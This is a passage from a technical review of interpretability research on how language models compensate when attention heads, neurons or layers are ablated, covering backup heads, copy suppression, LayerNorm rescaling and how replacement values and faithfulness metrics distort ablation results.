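The experiments on names and facts used narrow sets of prompts, and McGrath and colleagues removed whole layers, which is a drastic change. Rushing and Nanda tested whether self-repair also occurs when they ablate single heads on ordinary text. They used several sizes of Pythia, a family of open models, and GPT-2 Small, GPT-2 Medium and Llama-7B. They ran the Pythia and GPT-2 models on one million tokens from The Pile, Pythia's training text, and Llama-7B on a smaller sample.

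Rushing and Nanda ablated each attention head separately, replacing its output with the output it produced on unrelated text. Most heads have a large direct effect on only a few tokens. Averaging over all tokens would hide these cases, so they often looked only at the 2% of tokens on which a head's direct effect was largest.

In every model tested, many heads in the later layers showed self-repair. The repair was partial on average, so ablating a head still lowered the correct token's logit by a small but noticeable amount.

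The amount of repair varies widely around these averages, even for a single head. Rushing and Nanda plotted 5,000 tokens for each of four heads in Pythia-410M. On some tokens there was almost no repair. On others the repair exceeded the head's original direct effect, so the model gave the correct token a higher logit without the head than with it. One head often had a large direct effect, but the size of that effect did not predict how much the logit changed when the head was ablated. McGrath and colleagues had seen similar irregularity at some layers, and Rushing and Nanda had thought that ablating a smaller component might give a cleaner relation between direct effect and logit change.

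They conclude that self-repair is unlikely to follow a simple rule or have a single mechanism. They also avoid giving one overall percentage for it, because a head's direct effect on most tokens is close to zero, and dividing by such a small number can produce enormous percentages that dominate any average.

### Rescaling by the final LayerNorm

Rushing and Nanda found self-repair even for heads in the last layer of Pythia-1B. This was surprising because the attention heads and MLP in each Pythia layer work in parallel, so no head or MLP comes after those heads. The only later step that could compensate was the final LayerNorm, which divides the residual stream by a number proportional to the stream's overall size before the model turns it into logits.

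Call this number S in the intact model and S′ after the ablation. If no other component changes, the new logit is the old logit plus ΔDE, multiplied by S/S′ to account for the new scale. Subtracting the old logit gives:

Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × ΔDE

When a head strongly supports the correct token, its output tends to point the same way as the rest of the stream. Replacing that output with an unrelated one usually makes the stream smaller, so S′ is less than S and dividing by S′ leaves larger logits. Rushing and Nanda checked this for one head in Pythia-160M. S/S′ was above 1 for 91% of the tokens on which the head had its largest direct effects, and for an even higher share when they used an average or zero as the replacement.

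Small changes in scale matter because they apply to the whole logit. Suppose the correct logit is 10, the head's direct effect is 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. The first term adds 0.2 and the second subtracts 0.51, so the logit falls by 0.31. By the formula, self-repair is 0.19, more than a third of the direct effect, even though no other component changed its output.

But the rescaling also raises competing logits. A competing token with a logit of 9 would gain 0.18 from the same rescaling, so the correct token's lead over it would grow by only 0.02. Rescaling can therefore restore much of a single logit while barely changing the gap between two strong candidates.

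Rushing and Nanda estimate LayerNorm's contribution at around 30%, which they treat as a rough sign that rescaling matters. They sometimes describe this figure as a share of self-repair, but they calculate it by dividing LayerNorm's contribution by the head's direct effect. They also cap each token's result between 0 and 100%, because LayerNorm often restores more than the whole direct effect. They note that an average of 30% could partly mean that LayerNorm more than offsets the direct effect on 30% of tokens and does little on the others.

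The LayerNorm result suggests that at least some self-repair is a by-product of arithmetic the model would do anyway. When Rushing and Nanda first found self-repair, they assumed that models had in some sense learned to repair themselves.

### Neurons that erase less

Single neurons within MLP layers also show the erasure that McGrath and colleagues saw in whole layers. Suppose a head adds 1.0 to the correct logit and a later neuron responds to the head by subtracting 0.7, so that together they add 0.3. Ablating the head also stops the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3 and the formula gives 0.7 of self-repair. The numbers match the example at the start, but here no component has taken over the head's role. Rushing and Nanda call this anti-erasure.

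Researchers ablated one attention head in each of four models and looked for repair in the last MLP layer. A few neurons often did much of the repair. In Llama-7B, where that layer has 11,008 neurons, the strongest single neuron made up for at least a tenth of the head's direct effect in more than 40% of the cases they examined.

In Pythia-160M, the strongest neuron typically lowered the correct logit in the intact model and lowered it less after the ablation, as anti-erasure predicts. The layer as a whole almost always raised the correct logit, so measuring only the layer would have missed the neuron's opposite effect.

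These neurons are only part of the explanation. Rushing and Nanda estimate that around 40% of the neurons in the layer also change a little, in both directions, and that many of these changes cancel out. Looking only at the few strongest repairers among thousands of neurons makes the repair seem more concentrated than it is, because it leaves out the neurons that worked against it. Which neurons contribute most also varies with the text. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest repairers on more than 16% of the tokens where repair was greatest.

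Rushing and Nanda also discuss a broader explanation, the iterative inference hypothesis. On this view, the residual stream holds a draft of the answer, and each layer reduces the draft's remaining error. Several heads might be able to do the same task, and the first to do it would change the stream in a way that keeps later heads from repeating it. If that head were removed, a later one would do the task instead.

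Some of Rushing and Nanda's evidence fits the hypothesis. When they scaled up the output of one GPT-2 Medium head and included it in that head's input, the head's direct effect shrank. When they gave the backup name movers the residual stream that the name movers normally read, the backups started copying names. But some basic heads, such as those that attend to the previous token, do not seem to be repaired at all. They call this last observation anecdotal and the hypothesis speculative.

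### Newer models

Three papers from 2026 measure compensation in newer models, but none reports Rushing and Nanda's measure of self-repair on ordinary text. Their results therefore can't show whether newer models repair themselves more or less than Pythia or GPT-2.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, asked Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B whether factual statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried slightly more than half of the effect on the verdict. The researchers weakened the signal in those neurons and measured 81 later components. Of these, 52 shifted in a direction that offset the loss and 16 in a direction that added to it. The researchers attribute these shifts to fixed relationships present in the intact model. They chose components whose weights link them to words about truth or falsity, so the proportions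 may not hold for the rest of the model.

Ahmad and colleagues also found that rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the response, far below Rushing and Nanda's 30%. The two figures are not directly comparable, because Ahmad and colleagues measured how far one answer's logit exceeded the other's and tracked how particular components contributed to that difference. Rescaling changes the difference between two high logits much less than it changes either logit, which could partly explain the lower figure.

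In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that in five of seven families of open models, each layer's output tended to point partly against the previous layer's output, even with nothing ablated. They then varied how much of a layer's output reached the next layer in Llama 3.1 8B. When they doubled the output, the next layer opposed it more, and when they removed it, the next layer instead pushed in the direction of the removed output, which would restore part of it. This restoring push was strongest in the earlier layers.

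Patrawala and colleagues warn that removing a layer's whole output puts the model in a state that never occurs in normal use. They also found no such opposition between neighbouring layers in GPT-2. Since GPT-2 Small does compensate for the loss of name mover heads, correction between neighbouring layers can't be the general explanation of self-repair.

Gong and colleagues extended their tests to eight models outside the GPT-2 family. In all eight, adding the components that became more important after an initial removal made the circuit more complete than adding the same number of random components. This suggests that hidden backups are common, but it does not show how much of a loss they typically offset.

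### Ranking components by total effect

The simplest way to find the important parts of a model is to ablate each one, measure how far performance falls, and rank the parts by that drop, which is their total effect. McGrath and colleagues warn that this ranking does not fully reflect how the intact model works, and that the model may best withstand the loss of its more important components.

Rushing and Nanda are less worried, because a researcher looking for a circuit only has to decide which components belong in it, and a few usually matter far more than the rest. If one head matters a hundred times as much as a typical head, it will still rank near the top after later components make up for 70% of its loss. But they concede that borderline components could be wrongly included or excluded, and that repair on a narrow task can be complete. Removing all three name movers together reduced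 the lead by only 5%, so repair in that case was nearly complete.

Ranking by direct effect alone would not solve the problem. In Chinchilla, ablating early layers had large total effects, though those layers had almost no direct effect. The GPT-2 heads that steer the name movers away from "John" work through other heads too. Comparing the two measures is more informative than using either one:

| Direct effect | Total effect | Likely explanation |
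|---|---|---|
| Large | Large | The component contributes to the output, and little makes up for its loss |
| Large | Small | Other components or rescaling offset the loss |
| Small | Large | Later components use its output, or its removal disturbs them |
| Small | Small | It is irrelevant to the task, or it matters only after another component is gone |

Like a deficit after silencing a brain area, the large total effect in the third row doesn't show whether the ablated component was instructive or permissive. In the case described in the last row, a search that removes one component at a time will miss backups. Gong and colleagues ranked the heads of GPT-2 Small by the effect of ablating each one. The ranking placed one of the eight backup name movers above a randomly chosen other head about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

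Total effect is still the right measure for some purposes. For example, a developer who wants to delete one head to make a model smaller needs to know how the model will behave without it, whatever the mechanism. But heads that are safe to remove individually may not be safe to remove together.

There are too many combinations of heads to test them all, so Wang and colleagues searched for groups whose removal would affect their circuit and the whole model differently. Removing some of these groups opened a gap between the two of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original lead, so the circuit was still missing something the model could use, even though it already included the backups.

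Gong and colleagues first removed the name movers, then ranked the remaining heads by how much their ablation effects had grown. This ranked a backup head above a non-backup head about 94% of the time. The method needs a starting group of heads to remove, which a ranking by total effect may miss. Direct effect is a better way to choose that group, and Wang and colleagues used a similar measure to find the name movers.

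## Whether self-repair calls up backups or reveals fixed opposition

When researchers remove the three name movers from GPT-2 Small, the correct name keeps most of its lead because later heads change what they write. Two papers from 2026 explain that change differently. Gong and colleagues think some later heads are backups, which do little in the intact model and take over once the name movers are gone. Ahmad and colleagues think the later heads were already working against the name movers, and that ablation only removes what they were working against, without any head taking over.

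In both accounts the weights stay fixed, so they already determine how the model will respond to an ablation. The accounts disagree about what the later heads do in the intact model and how they respond as the name movers' signal weakens. This affects how to interpret an ablation. Backups would give the model a second way to produce the behaviour, which a description of the intact model leaves out. If the model has only fixed opposition, a small drop after ablation isn't evidence of redundancy.

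### Comparing a head's effect before and after a removal

Gong and colleagues call their method of finding backups conditional co-ablation. Given a starting set of heads S, such as the name movers, the researcher ablates every other head u twice, once with S present and once without it, and then computes:

score(u) = size of u's effect without S − size of u's effect with S

An ablation can change the logit of every token in the vocabulary. The size of its effect is the variance of those changes across tokens, weighted by the intact model's token probabilities and averaged over prompts. A shift shared by all the logits doesn't affect this variance. A head scores zero if ablating it has no effect in either condition or an equal effect in both, while a backup scores above zero.

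Measuring each head only in the intact model may not be enough, and Gong and colleagues prove this with a small made-up circuit:

output = q + (1 − q) × b

Here q is 1 when S is present and 0 when it is gone, and b is the activity of a backup, normally 1. While q is 1, the factor (1 − q) is zero, so removing b or changing it slightly does not affect the output. Another unit, n, also has an activity of 1 but is not in the formula, so removing or changing it has no effect either. Any score based only on a unit's activity and the effects of slightly changing or removing it must therefore be the same for b and n. Once S is gone, removing b takes the output from 1 to 0, while removing n still has no effect.

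The proof covers only measurements of one unit at a time. Other measurements on the intact GPT-2 Small can be used to find the backups. When Gong and colleagues ranked heads by how closely the size of their output followed that of the name movers, a backup ranked above a randomly chosen other head 93% of the time. Ranking heads by how strongly they attend to the correct name raised this to 96%. Both rankings require knowing which heads are the name movers or what they do.

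The AUC is the probability that a ranking places a backup head above a head that isn't a backup, and guessing gives 0.5. Conditional co-ablation reached 0.941. The best standard method that scores heads only in the intact model reached 0.665, using gradients to estimate the effect of removing each head. Measuring the size of each head's effect only after the name movers were removed gave 0.758, so most of the gain comes from comparing each head's effect before and after that removal.

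Gong and colleagues tested whether removing any three heads would disturb the model enough to make these backups look important. They searched 5,000 random trios and kept the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, in damage to the correct name's lead and in overall effect on the output. Starting from these trios, the method ranked the backups at an average AUC of 0.40, worse than guessing. The choice of heads therefore matters more than how much removing them disturbs the model.

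The ranking is less exact than the 0.941 may make it seem, because the eight documented backups are ranked among 133 other heads. Only four of the eight backups appear in the top eight. Some of the other four heads in the top eight may be real backups that the original study missed, since Gong and colleagues do not treat the documented list as complete.

### How dormant the backups are

Removing the name movers and the backups together does more damage than their separate effects predict, but the separate losses matter here too.

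| Heads removed | Sum of the losses when removed one at a time | Loss when removed together |
|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Eight backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All eleven | 0.67 | 1.30 |

The second row is evidence against the backups being dormant. Removing them from an intact model does slightly more damage than removing the name movers. Their combined direct effect on the lead is 0.57 in the intact model and rises to 1.68 when the name movers are removed. As a group, the backups seem to work well below their capacity in the intact model.

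The backups are also only part of the response. The remaining 133 heads went from lowering the lead by 0.77 to raising it by 0.39, a change of about 1.16, compared with 1.11 for the backups. These 133 heads include the two negative name movers, so a large part of the repair could come from heads that have stopped lowering the lead.

Gong and colleagues also removed the name movers while holding the backups' outputs at their intact values. The lead fell by a further 0.57, so the change in these heads accounts for some of the repair. This is good evidence about where the repair happens, but it doesn't show that the heads took over the name movers' function. Freezing a head that opposes the name movers would also reduce the repair, because its opposition would stay at its intact level.

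### A head that suppresses copying

McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, explain what one of the negative name movers, head 10.7, does on ordinary text. Language models often predict a word simply because it appeared earlier. Given "All's fair in love and", for example, the earlier layers may predict "love" again. Head 10.7 then works as follows:

1. Earlier components raise the logit of a token that is already in the text.
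2. The head attends back to that earlier token.
3. The head lowers the token's logit, which makes room for a better continuation, such as "war".

McDougall and colleagues looked for this behaviour in both the head's weights and its effect on real text. For about 85% of the vocabulary, when the head attends to a token, that token is among the ten whose logits it lowers most. When they deleted everything the head does except copy suppression, 76.9% of its direct effect on the model's output remained. This is an unusually complete account of one component, though it leaves almost a quarter of the effect unexplained.

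In the name task, the correct answer is a name from earlier in the sentence. The name movers raise its logit, and head 10.7 suppresses it as it would any copied word. Without the name movers, the model predicts the name less strongly, so the head suppresses it less, without having to detect that anything is missing. McDougall and colleagues calculate that the two negative heads account for 39% of the self-repair in this task, counting changes in the direct effects of all the heads after the name movers.

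In the intact model, the name movers make the backup heads attend less to the names they copy and make the negative heads attend more. Removing the name movers reverses both effects, so the backups copy more and the negative heads suppress less. Both kinds of repair therefore come from influences the name movers already had, but a negative head helps mainly by suppressing the answer less, while a backup contributes more to it.

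### Weakening a signal in steps

Ahmad and colleagues extend the idea of standing opposition beyond copying. In their true-or-false task, each true statement had a false partner that differed in only one attribute. One or two neurons, which they call the core, carry most of the verdict. They varied the strength of the core's signal instead of deleting it.

Suppose a core neuron has activity a on one statement and a′ on its partner. The midpoint between them, m, contains what the two statements have in common. The researchers set the neuron to

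a(λ) = m + λ × (a − a′)/2

where λ is the dose. At λ = 1, the neuron has its normal activity. At λ = 0, it no longer distinguishes true from false, and at λ = −1 it has the activity that belongs to the opposite statement. If a is 6 and a′ is 2, these three doses set the neuron to 6, 4 and 2.

At each dose, they measured the contribution of a later unit, such as a neuron. They replaced its activity with the value it takes on the partner statement, with the partner's core at the matching dose, and recorded how far the correct verdict's margin fell. A positive contribution supports the correct verdict and a negative one opposes it. They found that most contributions approximately follow a straight line:

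E(λ) = own + γλ

The term "own" is the unit's contribution when the core carries no signal. The slope γ measures how the contribution changes with the core's signal. Ahmad and colleagues call a unit with a negative slope a counterweight and one with a positive slope a relay. Of the 81 units, 52 are counterweights, which offset the loss of the core's signal, and 16 are relays, which add to the loss. The other 13 have slopes that are not reliably different from zero.

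One counterweight neuron in Qwen2.5-7B illustrates fixed opposition. Its fitted contribution is about −2.9 at λ = 1 and −1.8 at λ = 0, so removing the core's signal weakens the neuron's opposition to the correct verdict but doesn't end it. The examples that Ahmad and colleagues feature from the other three models also still oppose the verdict, on average, when the signal is gone, so it would be misleading to call any of these neurons a backup.

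However, a negative slope is a broad criterion. Suppose a unit has own = 0.5 and γ = −0.5. At λ = 1 its contribution is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, so removing it from the intact model has no effect. At λ = 0 its contribution is 0.5. The unit looks completely dormant and then appears to switch on, although its contribution follows the same line throughout. It meets both Ahmad and colleagues' definition of a counterweight and Gong and colleagues' definition of a backup.

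Joint ablation can't show which description is right. Suppose the core in this illustration itself adds 1.0 to the margin. Removing only the core lowers the margin by 0.5, because the other unit then supplies 0.5, and removing only the other unit doesn't change it. Removing both lowers it by 1.0, twice the sum of the separate reductions. A fixed linear response can therefore produce the same kind of excess that Gong and colleagues found with the eleven heads. As with joint lesions in brains, the excess shows that two parts interact, but not how.

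Even the circuit in Gong and colleagues' proof follows Ahmad and colleagues' law. The proof requires only q = 1 and q = 0. If q could also take values in between, the backup's contribution would be 1 − q, a straight line with own = 1 and γ = −1. Weakening S by a tenth would then expose a tenth of the backup's full contribution.

The two methods also tend to find different components because their criteria differ, and this explains some of the disagreement. Conditional co-ablation selects for effects that grow in size, so it would give a high score to the unit in the illustration and a low score to the Qwen neuron, whose opposition shrinks. Ahmad and colleagues' method counts both as counterweights.

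### A straight line or a threshold

The accounts do differ if a backup stays inactive until the signal falls below a threshold. The table compares the unit from the illustration with a hypothetical unit that has such a threshold.

| Strength of the core's signal (λ) | 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution of the linear unit | 0 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.5 |
| Contribution of the threshold unit | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

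An ordinary ablation compares the intact model with one other state. These units look the same in the two end columns, but an experimenter can tell them apart by testing intermediate doses.

Ahmad and colleagues fitted their lines at doses of 1, 0 and −1 and tested them at 0.5 and −0.5. The predictions typically missed by about 9% of the range of a unit's response. But the new doses lay between the old ones, where any smooth curve would predict fairly well. When they weighted the errors by the precision of the measurements, joining neighbouring measurements gave an error about four times smaller than the line's, and a curve with one bend gave an error about six times smaller. Ahmad and colleagues accept that the test shows that the response is smooth, but not that it is linear. The response levels off beyond λ = −1, so the law applies only to doses within the range of the core's normal activity.

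These results count against a shared, sharp threshold. They are weaker evidence about what happens on any one statement, because each measurement averages over several hundred pairs. If a unit switched on abruptly at a different dose for each pair, the average would still rise smoothly. Following individual pairs through many small doses would test this.

Ahmad and colleagues ran the same kind of experiment on the name task in GPT-2 Small. They varied the signal in two of the name movers, heads 9.6 and 9.9, by swapping the two names in each sentence. Ten of the circuit's heads are in later layers, where the change can reach them. Seven of these followed the law, all as counterweights. Head 10.7, the copy suppressor, had the steepest slope, at −0.89. The next steepest was −0.13.

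| Result | Heads |
|---|---|
| Follows the law, with a negative slope | Copy suppressor 10.7; name mover 10.0; backups 10.2, 10.10, 11.2, 11.6 and 11.9 |
| Slope too small to distinguish from zero | Backups 10.1 and 10.6 |
| Curved response | Negative name mover 11.10 |

(The roles are those that Ahmad and colleagues assign. Gong and colleagues do not count head 11.6 among the eight documented backups, though one of their own analyses also picked it out.)

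The response of head 11.10 may be curved because the head receives much of the name movers' influence through head 10.7, which also responds to the change. When Ahmad and colleagues controlled the signal in head 10.7 together with the name movers, the response of head 11.10 became nearly straight and its slope almost quadrupled. McDougall and colleagues had earlier found that the two negative heads can compensate for each other, because when one suppresses a token, it leaves less for the other to suppress.

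Gong and colleagues describe the response as recruitment, but they also found evidence that it is gradual. They scaled down the output of all three name movers in steps of a quarter and measured how much lead the model lost when they also ablated a backup. The average loss rose from 0.047 in the intact model to 0.062, 0.076, 0.090 and 0.104. These steps are almost equal and show no sign of a threshold, though each figure is an average over eight heads.

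The two studies disagree about head 10.6. Gong and colleagues use it as their example of a dormant backup because its direct effect on the lead rises from 0.07 to 0.21 when the name movers are removed. Ahmad and colleagues found no reliable response in it. Gong and colleagues also removed a third name mover, 10.0, but this can't explain the difference, because heads in the same layer of GPT-2 work in parallel and don't influence each other. The difference must come from how the teams changed the signal or measured the response. Ahmad and colleagues report that all ten heads pass their test with a different reference run, so conclusions about the weaker heads depend on such details.

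For this circuit, the evidence favours a gradual response over a switch, which supports Ahmad and colleagues' claim that the influence is always present. The model may still have backups, because a head that supplies part of the answer when the name movers are gone is a partial substitute for them, whether or not its response forms a straight line. The sign of a unit's contribution at λ = 0 is a better test of this than the slope. A positive value means the unit supplies some of what was lost, while a value at or below zero means only that it has stopped or reduced its opposition.

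### Limits of the two studies

Neither study shows how much self-repair in general comes from backups and how much from opposition. Gong and colleagues could check their ranking against known backups only in GPT-2 Small. They also measured how much repair each head carried by freezing heads one at a time, and compared this with their scores across four types of head and three sentence or sequence formats. The two agreed in direction in 11 of 12 cases, but the average correlation was only 0.12.

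Their results on eight other models, which had to continue a repeated sequence of tokens, also weaken the case against measuring on the intact model. Removing the main heads for this task plus ten heads selected by conditional co-ablation did, on average, 6.7 times as much damage as removing the main heads plus ten random ones. The figure was 6.9 times for ten heads selected by the best gradient method on the intact model. The problem in the proof is real but may be too rare to matter in these circuits. Conditional co-ablation also does worse with a poorly chosen starting set. Adding four unrelated heads to the name movers lowered its AUC from 0.94 to 0.74.

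Ahmad and colleagues studied one true-or-false task at the position where the model gives its answer. Their test on GPT-2 Small includes a useful control, because the law should not hold for heads too early for the change to reach. None of those heads passed the test for a slope. But when the researchers left the intact model out of the fit, one early head passed and two later ones failed, which makes the control less convincing.

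They also used the weights to measure how closely the direction the core writes to the residual stream matches the directions each unit reads. Across the 81 units, a closer match went with a steeper slope (rank correlation 0.73). This supports the idea that the connection exists before any ablation, but it doesn't distinguish opposition from support, because the measure ignores the sign of the slope.

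In GPT-2 Small, the match predicted the slope only for the weights that determine what a head looks for in the text. That fits McDougall and colleagues' finding that the name movers affect later heads by changing where they attend. The agreement between the two methods is more persuasive than the correlation, which is based on only ten heads.

### Why training might produce self-repair

If self-repair comes from fixed opposition, it is less puzzling that training produces it. The opposing component can be useful while the model is intact, and the repair would be a side effect.

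Copy suppression is the clearest example. Training penalises a model for giving a low probability to the token that comes next. Raising a probability from 99% to 99.9% reduces this penalty very little when the prediction is right and increases it much more when the prediction is wrong. McDougall and colleagues found that GPT-2 Small is somewhat overconfident, and that removing head 10.7's direct effect on the output changes the model's confidence more than removing any other head's. They speculate that such heads may form because they limit overconfidence, or because they correct early layers that copy too readily. Either function would help the model on ordinary text, without any ablation. A weaker form of copy suppression also occurs in Pythia models, which were trained without dropout.

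The opposition between neighbouring layers that Patrawala and colleagues describe may have a similar origin. It was not yet visible in the OLMo 7B model after 5% of its training, began to appear by 21%, and then grew stronger. The model therefore learns it from predicting text, before developers train it to follow instructions. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that one layer produces several possible features of the text and the next layer removes those that don't fit. The opposition is more frequent on numbers, dates and punctuation, whose meaning often depends on context, and when the preceding text is longer. These patterns are consistent with their interpretation but don't test it directly.

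They suggest that dropout may be why GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models lack this opposition, whereas Wang and colleagues suspected that dropout encourages backups. Both could be right, because spare copies protect a model when dropout randomly removes a part, while two parts that cancel each other out cause an error when one is missing.

The iterative inference hypothesis would explain how a head can be both a backup and a counterweight. Suppose an early component writes a signal that the sentence needs a name, and the first head to supply one writes a second signal that the name has been supplied. The first signal would give a later head a positive contribution of its own, and the second would cancel that contribution while the name movers are working, as in the illustration with own = 0.5 and γ = −0.5. In support of the hypothesis, Rushing and Nanda report that the backup name movers sometimes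 copy names on ordinary text with nothing ablated, which suggests that they are working parts of the model that the name task doesn't usually require.

The evidence for a "done" signal is less clear. When Rushing and Nanda fed heads their own output, some contributed less, as the hypothesis predicts, but others contributed more. McDougall and colleagues tested one possible signal, the predicted name itself. They edited that part of the name movers' output as the later heads read it, and most backups hardly changed. If the name movers suppress the backups, they must do so mainly through another part of their output, which nobody has identified.

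### Recovery from corrupted inputs

Models can also cope with damage to their input that was absent from their training. Garg and Beck (2026), in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, trained two small transformers, with 4 and 10 attention layers and no MLPs, to continue error-free number sequences such as 2, 4, 6, 8. In the tests, they blanked out or replaced between 10% and 90% of the numbers, and the models often still gave the number that would have followed the original sequence. They also tested five pretrained language models on questions with deleted, misspelled or replaced words. Those models could have learned to handle errors from the many in their training text, so the small models are better evidence that this ability can arise without training on damaged input.

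To find where the recovery happens, Garg and Beck restored the correct internal activity one position at a time. In the first layer of the larger model, this had about 20 times as much effect at a corrupted position as at a clean one. By the fourth or fifth layer, the clean positions mattered more, and in the late layers nearly all of the effect was at the position where the model makes its prediction. They also removed four, six or all eight heads from a single layer. Averaged across layers, accuracy changed little, though the average could hide a large effect in one layer.

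This supports the idea that training on a task can make a model robust to damage it has never undergone. It is weaker evidence about backups and counterweights, because a regular sequence repeats the same rule many times, so a model can ignore a corrupted number and work out the rule from the rest while every component works as usual. When a researcher ablates a head, the input is complete but a working part of the model is missing. Garg and Beck call the two problems "related but distinct".

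Another of Garg and Beck's results looks closer to Ahmad and colleagues' law. They moved the model's internal state from its clean value towards its corrupted value and compared the change in the output with a straight-line prediction. The prediction error was about eight times as large when the model failed to recover as when it succeeded. Further training on corrupted sequences made the response straighter and raised from 40% to 90% the share of numbers they could corrupt before accuracy fell to 50%. But they measured the whole output's response, while Ahmad and colleagues measured single units. A nearly straight overall response could come from backups, from counterweights or from the corrupted numbers having little influence on the model. Holding later heads at fixed outputs during these tests, as Gong and colleagues did after removing the name movers, would show whether any heads are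 responsible for both kinds of recovery.

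## How the choice of replacement value distorts an ablation

Self-repair makes an ablation understate what a component does. An ablation can also overstate it, because later components may respond badly if the researcher replaces the missing output with a value that they never received in training.

### Lost information and unusual values

Suppose a component outputs 4, 5 or 6 equally often, depending on the input. A later unit subtracts 5 and passes on the result, so the rest of the model normally receives −1, 0 or 1. The table compares three replacements for the component's output. The error is the average squared difference between what the rest of the model receives and what it would normally receive for the same input.

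| Replacement | Remainder passed on | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Always 5, the average | 0 | 0.67 |
| 4, 5 or 6 at random | −1, 0 or 1 | 1.33 |
| Always 0 | −5 | 25.67 |

None of these replacements depends on the input, so all three remove the same information. Setting the output to 5 raises the loss by 0.67, because the information about whether the value should have been 4, 5 or 6 is lost. Setting it to 0 adds another 25, which comes entirely from the choice of 0. Zero ablation would therefore make the component look almost 40 times as important as mean ablation would. In a real model, the harm is harder to predict, because the later components were never trained to handle −5.

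Li and Janson use "deletion" for the loss of information and "spoofing" for the damage caused by the replacement value. The replacement value may lead the model to treat the input as a different, ordinary input. It may also conflict with other components' outputs, so that later components receive a combination that no training text produced.

### The least harmful constant

To reduce spoofing, Li and Janson replace a component's output with the constant that does the least damage. They call this optimal ablation and define the constant as

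a* = the value of a that minimises the average of L(M(x, a), M(x))

Here M(x) is the intact model's prediction on input x, M(x, a) is its prediction when the component outputs a, and L measures how far apart the two predictions are. In the example above, a* is 5 when L is squared error. The best constant isn't always the average, though. A component that outputs only 4 or 6 also averages 5, a value the later components never normally receive. No formula gives a* for a real model, so Li and Janson start from the average and adjust it in small steps that reduce the damage.

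By definition, no fixed replacement value can do less damage than a*. Neither can a random replacement that ignores the input, because its damage is the average of the damage its possible values would do, and at least one of those values must do no more than that average. Since a* also contains no information about the input, any extra damage from these other replacements must come from the values they use.

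Li and Janson measured this extra damage for the attention heads and MLP layers of GPT-2 Small on the name task. The figures are for the median component.

| Method | Damage under optimal ablation, as a share of this method's damage | Share due to the replacement value |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 11.1% | 88.9% |
| Resample ablation | 17.7% | 82.3% |
| Mean ablation | 33.0% | 67.0% |

They also tried replacing each component's output with its output on the same sentence with different names. This should cause fewer conflicts, because the rest of the sentence stays the same, but it works only for tasks where such a swap is possible. The resulting ranking of components was close to the one from optimal ablation (rank correlation 0.907), less close to the one from mean ablation (0.825), and much less close to the one from zero ablation (0.590).

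Optimal ablation does the least damage by definition, so only the size of the gap is informative, and these figures come from one task in one small model. Even the best constant may give later components somewhat misleading input. Optimal ablation also doesn't prevent self-repair, so it can still understate what a component does. Like mean ablation, it misses permissive roles such as that of area A in the threshold circuit, because area A's output never varies. To test whether the circuit needs that output at all, a researcher still has to remove it.

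The replacement can also change which parts of a model seem to matter. To find where GPT-2 XL recalls a fact, researchers hide the subject of a sentence such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of". They then restore the normal activity of a few layers at a time and measure how much of the lost probability of "Paris" returns. When random noise hid the subject, restoring five neighbouring attention layers at the last word recovered at most 20.2%. When Li and Janson hid it with an optimised constant, restoring layers 30 to 34 recovered 42.6%, but the average recovery for five-layer windows centred on layers 15 to 23 fell from 7.0% to 1.7%. Part of the higher peak is expected, because they chose the constant to bring the restored model as close as possible to its normal confidence. That choice doesn't explain the drop in the middle layers, which suggests that noise had made those layers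 look more important than they are.

### Scores for whole circuits

Researchers often test a proposed circuit by ablating everything outside it and measuring how much of the model's performance remains, which they call the circuit's faithfulness. For the 26-head circuit in GPT-2 Small, Wang and colleagues reported that the correct name kept 87% of its lead. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, repeated the test with small, reasonable changes to the method.

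| Change | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Ablate connections between components, not whole components | Higher |
| Use resample ablation, not mean ablation | Lower, though clearly so only for whole components |
| Ablate at every token position, not only specific ones | Lower |
| Calculate the mean from more sentences | Higher |
| Calculate a percentage for each sentence before averaging | Higher |

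The last change affects only how the score is calculated. Suppose the whole model's leads on two sentences are 4 and 1, and the circuit alone produces leads of 2 and 2. Dividing the circuit's total lead of 4 by the model's total of 5 gives 80%, but averaging the percentages for each sentence, 50% and 200%, gives 125%.

A score above 100% means the circuit alone favours the correct name more strongly than the whole model does. The median was well above 100% when Miller and colleagues ablated connections at specific token positions, the version closest to Wang and colleagues' claim about the circuit. Scores also varied so much between sentences that the circuit matched the model on average but not on many individual sentences.

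Some of the disagreement arises because different ablations test for different things. Miller and colleagues show this with a tiny transformer compiled from a written program, so its workings were known. At each position in a text, the model outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One connection carries information about the current position to an attention head. That information is the same for every text, so resample ablation leaves it intact and the connection can be left out of the circuit. Zero ablation destroys the information, so the connection has to be included.

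Earlier researchers had used this model to evaluate three automatic methods of finding circuits. They ran the methods with resample ablation but checked the results against a list of correct connections based on zero ablation, and the methods appeared to make mistakes. Miller and colleagues used the correct list for resample ablation and had all three methods score connections. Every method then recovered the circuit perfectly.

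This case also shows a limit of testing for a permissive role by swapping a part's activity for its own activity at another moment. Such a swap can reveal only information that differs between the inputs. The position signal is the same across texts, so swapping it changes nothing and the connection counts as permissive, even though the model uses the information it carries.

Miller and colleagues conclude that a set of prompts has no single correct circuit until the researcher specifies the ablation. For the name task, they recommend zero ablation if the researcher wants the circuit to include the parts that decide a name should come next, and mean ablation if the researcher takes that decision as given. This makes published scores hard to compare, since no two of the seven earlier studies they reviewed used the same method.

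Li and Janson's results suggest that spoofing also lowers the scores of good circuits. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit they found of the same size as the researchers' hand-built one did only 29% less damage. Under the other replacements, circuits smaller than the hand-built one did 84 to 85% less damage. Li and Janson argue that a circuit based on careful study of the model should not be so far from the best, so the other methods must be lowering its score through the values they insert elsewhere. That is plausible but assumes that the hand-built circuit is roughly right.

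### Patching a single direction

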